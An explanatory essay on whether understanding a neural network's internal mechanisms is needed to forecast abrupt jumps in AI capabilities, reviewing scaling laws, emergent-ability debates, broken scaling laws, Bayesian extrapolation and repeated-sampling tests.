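# Whether mechanistic understanding is needed to anticipate breaks in AI capability trends

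## What is a break in a capability trend, and what does it mean to anticipate one?

Researchers forecast what AI systems will be able to do mostly by plotting the performance of past models, fitting a curve and extending it. Some capabilities, however, have appeared abruptly, at points where researchers had no reason to expect them from the curve. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations a trained neural network performs and which of its parts perform them. Some of its practitioners hope that it could help predict these abrupt changes. Others suspect that careful testing of a model's outputs would work as well. The question matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a sudden ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities would leave developers and governments less time to prepare than a gradual one.

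### Loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The standard measure of success is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

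L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, while a model that gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30 nats.

Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more parameters, data and computing power, according to an introduction by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. A common form is L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A and α are fitted constants. The formula contains no term for how the model arrives at its predictions.

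People usually want to know something other than a model's loss, such as whether it can do arithmetic or write working code. They measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores tend to improve as loss falls, but less evenly. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which language models did poorly until they reached a certain scale, when their scores jumped.

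Researchers collect the points on such curves by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved part-way through training. Each checkpoint can be tested as if it were a finished model. A seed is the random starting state that differs between training runs with otherwise identical settings. Averaging across seeds can hide abrupt changes, because if ten runs each jump at a different step, their mean rises gradually.

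A break is a point where a trend departs from the curve that had fitted it until then, either by changing slope or by jumping. It is always a break in a particular measure. For example, accuracy on addition can jump at a scale where the loss curve shows nothing unusual, because the loss is averaged over all the text and addition makes up a tiny share of it.

### Three axes on which a trend can break

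When a trend is plotted against training time, the points are checkpoints from one run. The Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches a small example in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorises its training examples, and its accuracy on sums outside the training set jumps only later.

When a trend is plotted against scale, each point is a separate model. The models share a training recipe but differ in size or training compute. The jump in three-digit addition occurred in a trend of this kind.

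When capability is plotted against calendar time, each point is the best system of its date, however it was built. Methods change over time, and a break can occur without any change to a network. CSET notes that just asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. CSET also describes a series of forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The forecasts made in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, while those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

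Investigators can inspect different things depending on whether a trend is measured over a training run, scale or calendar time. During a training run, the network already exists, and the next checkpoint will differ from it only slightly. With scale, the larger model does not exist yet, so investigators can study only smaller related models. With calendar time, the method that will produce the break may not exist either. Success in forecasting breaks within a run is therefore weak evidence that breaks can be forecast across scale or calendar time.

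Much of the literature discusses breaks under the name of emergence. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, argued that emergence allows machine-learning systems to change character quickly. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Emergence in his sense can be gradual, so it does not always produce a break. He also argued that if AI trends are breaking more and more often, extrapolating that pattern implies that pure extrapolation will fail. As evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, he listed four transitions, dated to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and granted that selection and recency had probably biased the list. His argument gives forecasters reason to worry,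 but four hand-picked cases are not enough to establish a rate.

Anticipating a break means raising an alarm about a specified capability before it appears. The lead time is how early the alarm comes, measured in training steps or model scale. A false alarm is one raised on a run or model in which the capability never appears. Lead time and false alarms both matter, because a method that always raises an alarm would miss no breaks but would be useless. A forecast can also be partial. It may identify what is coming but not when, or give the date of a jump but not its size.

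### Signals from outside and inside the network

A behavioural measure is anything computed from a model's outputs. Examples include benchmark scores, the probability the model assigns to a correct answer it does not yet give, and its score after fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on a task. An internal signal is anything computed from the model's weights or from its activations, the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input.

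One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network tracks verb tense, a researcher records its activations on many sentences, labels each sentence past or present, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that probes can also pick up spurious correlations.

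Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in one of its components. A researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the component's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that helps cause the answer.

Repeating such tests over many components can isolate a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identified computation. According to the survey, researchers usually choose a task, treat the network as a graph of connected parts, use interventions such as patching to find the parts that matter, and then propose and test a description of each part's job. Finally, they check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether it omits any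 that matter. The results are often rough, and a circuit may match the network well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples. The idea that networks consist of such intelligible circuits is a working assumption, which *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, a list of open problems for interpretability researchers, introduces with the words "If you buy the fundamental claim".

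Some internal signals are better understood than others. In the remainder-addition network, the solution that works on new sums relies on Fourier features, which are wave-like representations of the numbers. Someone who knows this can track the strength of those features during training. This is a mechanistic signal because it was chosen based on an understanding of the computation it tracks. The effective dimension of the activations (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary) can also rise or fall before a jump. If it is used as a warning without anyone knowing why it changes, it is an unexplained internal statistic. A probe can supply either kind of signal, so the tool used doesn't determine which kind it is. If unexplained statistics gave as good a warning as mechanistic signals, it would still be worthwhile to look inside a model, but anticipating a break would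 not require understanding how the model works.

### Three meanings of "needed"

The strongest claim is that nobody can forecast a break without understanding its mechanism. The survey comes close to this when it calls predicting model behaviour in new situations "difficult (arguably impossible) without understanding model internals". One good counterexample would refute the claim of impossibility, and there are at least candidates. Steinhardt's later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, offers two principles that don't require inspecting a network. The first is that a capability that would lower training loss but is absent from current models is a good candidate to appear later. The second is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. Checked against past cases, the first principle fits arithmetic and in-context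 learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), but it fits step-by-step reasoning less clearly, which is why he adds the second. These checks explain capabilities that had already appeared, and neither principle predicts when a capability will emerge or at what scale. The principles do show that someone can name a plausible future capability without knowing the circuit behind it.

A more modest claim is that understanding a mechanism gives earlier or more reliable warning than behavioural measures do. The survey mostly hopes for this kind of improvement. It says that a better mechanistic understanding of training "could enhance the ability to predict when certain capabilities will appear", and that such forecasts would give companies and governments more time to prepare. It lists this as an open problem and adds that interpretability research would have to describe how mechanisms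 change during training, whereas most current work studies a finished network making a single prediction. A test of the claim should compare an internal signal with the best behavioural measure available, since beating a crude benchmark score would be weak evidence.

The remaining claim is that forecasters need to understand the mechanism behind a trend to know that it still applies, even if that understanding doesn't supply the forecast itself. A forecaster may have an excellent curve and still not know whether it covers the next model, which has a new architecture or a new kind of training. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda, has a related aim, which is to learn how training shapes a system's cognition well enough to predict the behaviour that untested training pipelines will produce. It reports initial evidence from one toy setting and gives scaling the approach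 to large language models as its main uncertainty.

### The argument for need, and the main reply

The general argument has three premises. A fitted trend continues only if the process that produced the past data continues. A new kind of computation inside the network changes that process. The outputs of earlier models or checkpoints may not show that the change is coming. If all three hold, a forecaster who sees only outputs can miss a break that someone who understands the network would anticipate.

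Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) write about safety rather than capability trends in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, but their work is useful for the second and third steps. They ask when training will produce a network that itself runs a search, generating possible actions, evaluating them and choosing among them. They argue that whether a network does this depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A network that has stored good responses and one that finds them by search could score the same on every test so far but perform differently on a new problem. They also write that the conditions under which training produces such networks are "very poorly understood", and that knowing them would make it possible to predict where learned search is more likely.

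Their toy model shows how a switch of computation can bend a curve. An environment contains N different situations, each of which demands its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend the budget on tuning responses directly, which spreads the effort over all N situations, or on building a search procedure that applies x bits afresh to whichever situation arises. Building the procedure costs f(x). Each situation then receives

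(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this sum largest.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f general, but a simple example shows the effect. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, so that f(x) = 50x. With N = 10 situations, a bit of search would use up 5 bits of direct tuning per situation, so direct tuning is the better use of P and each situation gets 100 bits. With 25 situations each gets 40, and with 50 each gets 20. A forecaster who fits 1,000/N to these points will predict 10 bits at N = 100. Above 50 situations, however, search is the better use of P. If the network has room to run it, all 1,000 bits go to search, and each situation gets 20 bits however large N becomes. The curve therefore flattens at N = 50, with no sign of the change in the earlier points.

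The same example weakens a simple version of the case for looking inside. Below 50 situations the network contains no search, so an inspection would find none. The forecaster would have needed a theory of how many resources search requires. Inspection helps only if real training leaves a precursor, an internal change that comes before the capability shows in behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues, who concede that their model rests on questionable simplifications, give one reason to expect a period without visible progress, which is that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves. But training proceeds by small improvements, so it doesn't directly favour parts that bring no improvement. Those parts have to develop for some other reason, such as being useful for another task. In the remainder-addition network, the Bau Lab's account attributes the development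 partly to weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, which favours the general solution over the memorised one while the training loss stays flat.

The main reply to the argument is that processes do change, but the change shows in a model's outputs if one measures the right ones. CSET describes how Stanford researchers studying three-digit addition replaced all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit for nearly correct answers. Performance then improved smoothly with scale, and they could predict the jump in the original score from the smooth curve. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 50% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 12.5% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 73%. When a jump arises this way, a behavioural measure already shows it coming, and understanding the mechanism adds little to the forecast.

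CSET criticizes this reply because the Stanford researchers devised their smoother scores after others had found the jumps. For a complicated capability, such as real help in planning a biological attack, nobody can easily say in advance which partial successes to count, and no one can track a capability that no one has thought to measure. Interpretability currently has much the same limitation, because researchers begin the search for a circuit by choosing a task that the model can already perform. According to the survey, as of 2025, methods based on interpretability "do not currently outperform black-box baselines", which are methods that make no use of a network's internals.

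## How well do forecasts from loss work, and why do they miss breaks?

Fitting a scaling law to a language model's loss is the best-tested way to forecast its performance without looking inside it. Forecasters have used these laws to predict the final loss of large training runs with very small errors, but the laws are much less accurate for predicting what a model will be able to do.

### The formula and its record

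A scaling law that separates the effect of model size from the effect of data has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E, as before, is the loss that no amount of scale removes. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much extra loss from its limited size. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many small models and finding the values that best fit the models' losses.

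The simpler law L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) follows from this one, with a new constant in place of A. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is about 6ND. If C is fixed, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens, which shrinks the first extra term and enlarges the second. Loss is lowest when the two terms are in a fixed ratio, and both then fall in proportion to C^(−α), with α = ab/(a+b). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as the basis for planning experiments.

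Loss falls steadily but slowly as compute increases. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all the studies that leave out E. With that exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

The best-known success is OpenAI's highly accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a law of the form L(C) to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that was not part of the training data.

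Forecasters outside the large companies have since had similar results. Marin's *About Delphi* describes an open suite of language models, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters. The Marin team registered a forecast of that model's final loss in advance, based on runs that used 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

Forecasts of this quality require careful training of the small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The accuracy of the laws depended mainly on how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a researcher chooses before training. They could not estimate a usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they got a rough law with 64 and an accurate one with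 256. A point that lies off the curve may therefore reflect a badly tuned model rather than a break.

Long extrapolations also depend heavily on E, which is hard to estimate from small models because their loss is still well above it. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that differ in where they place the layers that keep activations in a stable range. When they estimated a separate E for each version, one appeared to overtake the other at scales larger than any they had tested, but it stayed behind when they fit the same data assuming a single E for both.

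### From loss to tasks

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems, where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempted programs that work, fell roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI extrapolated this trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

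However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and applied the power law only where every model in the comparison could solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore forecast improvement in skills that the small models already had to some degree, and could not have forecast the arrival of a skill they lacked. The report also describes a trend that failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the decline.

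Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used published results on 46 tasks to check whether each task's score was close to a linear function of some simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

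Not all of these 28 tasks count as missed breaks. Sharp rises and changes of direction are breaks, but noise and the lack of a trend are different problems. A task may also seem to have no trend only because the models are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models, but the trend was clearer in another group with a wider range of losses.

Small details of an experiment can change the result. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that two earlier research projects had both used, and three showed different trends in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one project and improved cleanly in the other. The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the result. When the researchers measured loss on web text, one training corpus looked better for a question-answering task called CoQA. When they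 measured it on computer code, a different corpus looked better. A forecaster who finds a clean relationship in one setting therefore has to check it again in each new one.

Earlier in the same year, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, had reported a much tighter relationship. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared each model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell close to a single curve:

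L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on those data can reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size or the optimiser settings hardly moved the curve, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved it only slightly. Changing the training data moved it a lot. Lourie and colleagues (2026) adopted this finding as a working assumption and checked it on several tasks that small models can do. Accuracy followed the same trend with loss in both versions of the transformer they compared.

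The two sets of findings are compatible because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, which can improve long before accuracy does. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, but its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve as closely as it did on other tests. Its accuracy could later rise abruptly without the loss leaving that curve. Some of the irregularity in task scores arises because answers are marked simply right or wrong, which hides changes in the underlying probabilities.

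Comparing models is also easier than forecasting what a new one can do. Suppose models with the same training data and loss have the same abilities. If one of them acquires a skill abruptly at a loss of 2.1 nats, the others should acquire it at about 2.1 nats too. This helps a developer who has already seen the jump once, but no one could have used it to predict the jump in the first model to reach 2.1 nats. Lourie and colleagues accept this limit and recommend loss to researchers who want to improve a model without changing its training data. They say these researchers can rely on loss without being able to predict which capabilities will appear.

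### A new skill barely changes the average

One reason that loss forecasts miss breaks is dilution: averaging over all the text hides a skill that affects little of it, such as addition. Suppose a model acquires a skill that matters for 0.1% of tokens, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 1. The probability it gives to the correct token rises from about 5% to about 37%, which is a large change in behaviour. The average loss falls by only

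0.001 × (3 − 1) = 0.002 nats

A 0.002-nat drop in loss is too small for even a very good forecast to detect. The Delphi forecast's 0.2% error is equal to 0.004 nats for a model with an average loss of 2 nats. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, 2% more compute would also lower that model's loss by 0.002 nats. A forecaster who saw a loss 0.002 nats below the prediction would therefore have no reason to suspect a new skill.

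*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging loss over tokens hides information that would help to forecast task scores. It presents a neural network that predicts those scores from the losses on individual tokens, and reports better forecasts than those from average loss. The method requires no understanding of the model's internal computations, but it can help to anticipate a break only if the coming change has already begun to affect some of the token losses.

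Dilution explains why a single new skill is hard to see in the loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the whole smooth loss curve is made up of many small drops, each from learning a new skill. In their model, predicting text draws on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the ones that are most often useful first.

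The mathematics is short. Let the k-th most useful skill help with a fraction p_k of tokens, where

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to the sum of p_k over all the skills it still lacks. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

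L − E ∝ n^(−α)

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss is also a power law in model size.

With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills always cuts the avoidable loss by about 24%. But when a network with 1,000 skills learns one more, it removes only about 0.04% of its avoidable loss. The loss curve would look smooth, even though the network made all its progress in jumps.

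Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, a small network receives a string of 100 random bits and must compute whether the number of ones in three positions is odd or even. The positions differ between subtasks. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. It generally dropped at smaller scales for common subtasks than for rare ones, and the average loss over all 500 followed a power law.

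The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured losses on about ten million tokens for models in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. That fits their theory if several skills help with the same token. They acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual, and that some of the abrupt drops may be noise, since they had only one run at each size. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law, but the largest model didn't fit it, and they excluded that model when estimating the exponent.

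It is therefore still uncertain whether language models learn in discrete steps. But the artificial dataset shows that abrupt changes in ability can occur all along a smooth loss curve, so a forecaster can't take a smooth curve as evidence that no break is near.

The theory also suggests a way to forecast skills. Michaud and colleagues note that someone who could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text might be able to forecast when a network would learn it. This would require studying the data but not the network, and someone would have to think of the skill in advance. Michaud and colleagues also tried to list skills from the network itself, by grouping tokens for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. They used only tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well, so the list could include only skills that the model already had.

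### The points before a break do not determine it

A forecaster can avoid dilution by tracking the error on one task. The forecast may still fail, because the points before a break can contain almost no information about it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give a formula that makes it possible to calculate how little. It joins several power laws with smooth bends:

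y = E + A·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance such as error or loss, and x is the quantity that grows, such as parameters, data or compute. E is the limit that y approaches, A sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its initial slope on a graph with logarithmic axes. There are n breaks. Break i happens at scale dᵢ and changes the slope by cᵢ, and a smaller fᵢ makes the break sharper. With no breaks, the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law.

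Take a curve with a single break, with c = 0.5 and f = 0.25. The break multiplies the part of y above E by

(1 + (x/d)⁴)^(−0.125)

This factor is almost exactly 1 until x gets close to d:

| Scale x, relative to the break scale d | How far the break lowers the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 10 | 68% |

A forecaster with data up to a tenth of the break scale would need to detect a change of about 0.001%. At half the break scale, the change is about 0.8%, which might be measurable, but a fitted curve with a slightly steeper initial slope could absorb part of it. More gradual breaks can be detected earlier. With f = 1 and the same change of slope, the curve at a tenth of the break scale is 4.7% lower than it would be without the break.

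Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones, and it extrapolated most accurately on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The best competitor came first on 14% and 10%. But in most of the curves they plot, the points used for fitting fall on both sides of a break, so the forecaster could already see the bend. They also note that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the formula will hold beyond that data.

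Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit addition, using between 144 and 1,008 example sums and averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. Improvement became much faster at a break near 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when they had some points from datasets of at least 720 examples, well beyond the break.

They then tested whether more runs would solve the problem by generating noiseless points from the fitted formula, which simulates an unlimited number of seeds. They still needed points up to at least about 415 examples, so the forecast worked only once the data had reached the break. The developer of a very large model is in a much worse position because they can't repeat each run a thousand times.

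This limit is partly practical. A forecaster who knew the correct formula and had exact values could in principle work out its constants from even a faint trace of the break. But real measurements are noisy, and nobody knows the correct formula for a real network, so two curves can agree to within the noise at every measured point even if one later breaks and the other continues. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no method can currently extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

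Their conclusion concerns forecasts from a single curve. A forecaster might get the missing information from a different behavioural measure, from a model that has already passed the break, or from knowing what the network has to learn first. Understanding the network's mechanisms could help with the last of these.

### Whether Bayesian extrapolation removes the limit

Bayesian forecasting seems to offer a way around the problem. The forecaster starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible curve based on past experience, and updates these probabilities as data come in. For example, a flat curve could mean that the model has reached its limit or that a sharp improvement has not begun yet. A Bayesian can give some probability to each explanation instead of having to choose one by fitting a single curve.

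Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) present a forecasting method of this kind in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They generated artificial scaling curves, some with breaks, and trained a transformer to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. Given the first points of a real curve, the transformer produces a probability distribution for the points that follow. In tests on real scaling curves, it estimated uncertainty better than the other Bayesian methods they compared.

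In training, however, the transformer never had to predict a new break in an artificial curve that fell throughout. When such a curve contained breaks, Lee and colleagues always hid only part of its last segment, so the transformer had already seen every break. They considered unexpected future breaks "inherently too difficult to predict" when a curve is falling, and found that including them led to excessive uncertainty and poor predictions.

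The researchers treated rising curves differently. In some experiments, error rises with scale for a while and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. Because past rising curves have usually turned down again, they trained the transformer to expect a downturn. The method can anticipate this change of direction, but only because forecasters have seen the pattern many times before.

On a falling curve, the method's stated uncertainty largely leaves out the possibility of a new break, so the range is too narrow for a forecaster who is worried about breaks. Adding future breaks to the prior would widen the range to reflect how often past curves had broken. The wider range would represent the uncertainty more accurately and help a developer decide how much margin for error to leave.

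Bayesian extrapolation can represent the uncertainty better, but it still would not show which curves are about to break. Well before a sharp break, a curve that will break looks so much like one that won't that the data hardly change the probability of a break. Suppose that 10% of past curves broke over a comparable range, and that the data so far are 1.05 times as likely on a curve with a coming break as on one without. The probability of a break then rises only from 10% to 10.4%.

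## Can behavioural tests forecast a jump without looking inside the model?

Forecasters can learn more about a capability than a single curve shows by giving partial credit, letting the model try many times, fine-tuning it or comparing it with other models. None of these methods involves looking inside the network. How well they work depends partly on why capabilities seem to jump, which researchers have disputed since 2022.

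### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of examples from published results. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² operations, but did much better when trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

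The Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how easily people can misread a flat performance curve. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

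In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps. They are the Stanford researchers whose work on addition CSET described. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right to score at all, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each step is p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

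| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, its success rate on the whole task rises more than fivefold. However, predicting that rise from the accuracy on each step magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.95 and the true accuracy is 0.94 or 0.96, the success rate on the whole task will be 54% or 66% instead of 60%.

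Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. It doesn't explain why accuracy on the individual steps rises above chance, and some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions that have no steps to give credit for. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. The loss fell even in small models whose scores were flat, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

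A jump in the whole-task score can also matter even if another measure of the same ability improves smoothly. A program that is 90% correct may be useless, so a forecaster has to convert the trend in the smoother measure back into the whole-task score.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some breaks remain when researchers change the scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints from each run on 12 tasks. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of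 GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Both measures began to improve markedly at a similar loss. The Brier score also fell before the threshold, but they note that a lower score doesn't always mean the model is better at the task.

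This result seems to conflict with the early improvement in loss that Wei and colleagues found. Both can be true because a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 2%, and a larger model gives each of them 24%. The loss on the correct letter falls from 3.9 nats to 1.4, but only because the larger model has learned to answer with a letter. It still gives the correct letter no more probability than the others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that the successive steps used to calculate accuracy from a model's probabilities make the score less predictable.

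A forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 nats would have seen four flat curves. The threshold applies only to models with the same training text, architecture and tokenizer.

A skill can also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task in which each level of difficulty requires a transformer to have a minimum number of layers. Someone who knows what computation the task requires can rule out models that are too shallow. A model with enough layers may still fail to learn the task, and nobody knows the minimum for most real tasks.

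### Jumps that depend on the seed

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size, so where a jump appears may depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, because some runs had learned to handle longer numbers and others had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once the successful cluster became the larger one.

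Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters when they scored each model by its highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous measure, so the choice of score didn't create the clusters.

Suppose that a training run succeeds with probability 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The first success will come at the smallest size 10% of the time, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the fourth 23%, and all four runs will fail in the remaining 2% or so of cases. Developers using identical methods could therefore report jumps at quite different sizes, and no forecast could do better than give the probabilities.

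The evidence from language models is more limited because hundreds of full training runs would be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues approximated them with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached roughly 25%. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached roughly that score when 10% of the data came from MMLU. This jump mostly concerns learning to answer in the right format, so it is weaker evidence about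 how models acquire knowledge or reasoning.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ordinary training runs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. It also finds abrupt gains that depend on the seed, and links them to the moment a model learns the attention patterns the task requires.

Random variation makes a single forecast harder, but it can also warn of a jump. In the addition experiment, the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when depth was fixed, before most runs succeeded. A forecaster with many small runs could have noticed the rare successes and concluded that larger models would probably learn the skill too. This method is purely behavioural, but it takes a lot of compute and works only if the small models are large enough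 to succeed occasionally.

### Measuring very rare successes

Repeated sampling can detect rare successes within a single model. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PassUntil, a method in which a model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of around 0.001%, which an ordinary test with one attempt per question would record as zero.

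They derive a scaling law for these rates from the law for loss. The probability of generating a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is minus the sum of their losses. If each of those losses falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, the success rate is

P(N) = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are fitted constants. On a graph of log(−log P) against log N, this is a straight line.

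Suppose c·N^(−α) is 10 for the smallest model and α is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies c·N^(−α) by 0.63, and the success rate rises from 0.005% to 0.18%, 1.9%, 8.1% and 20%. A test that can't detect rates below 1% would show two failures followed by an abrupt rise, while repeated sampling would show five points on a straight line.

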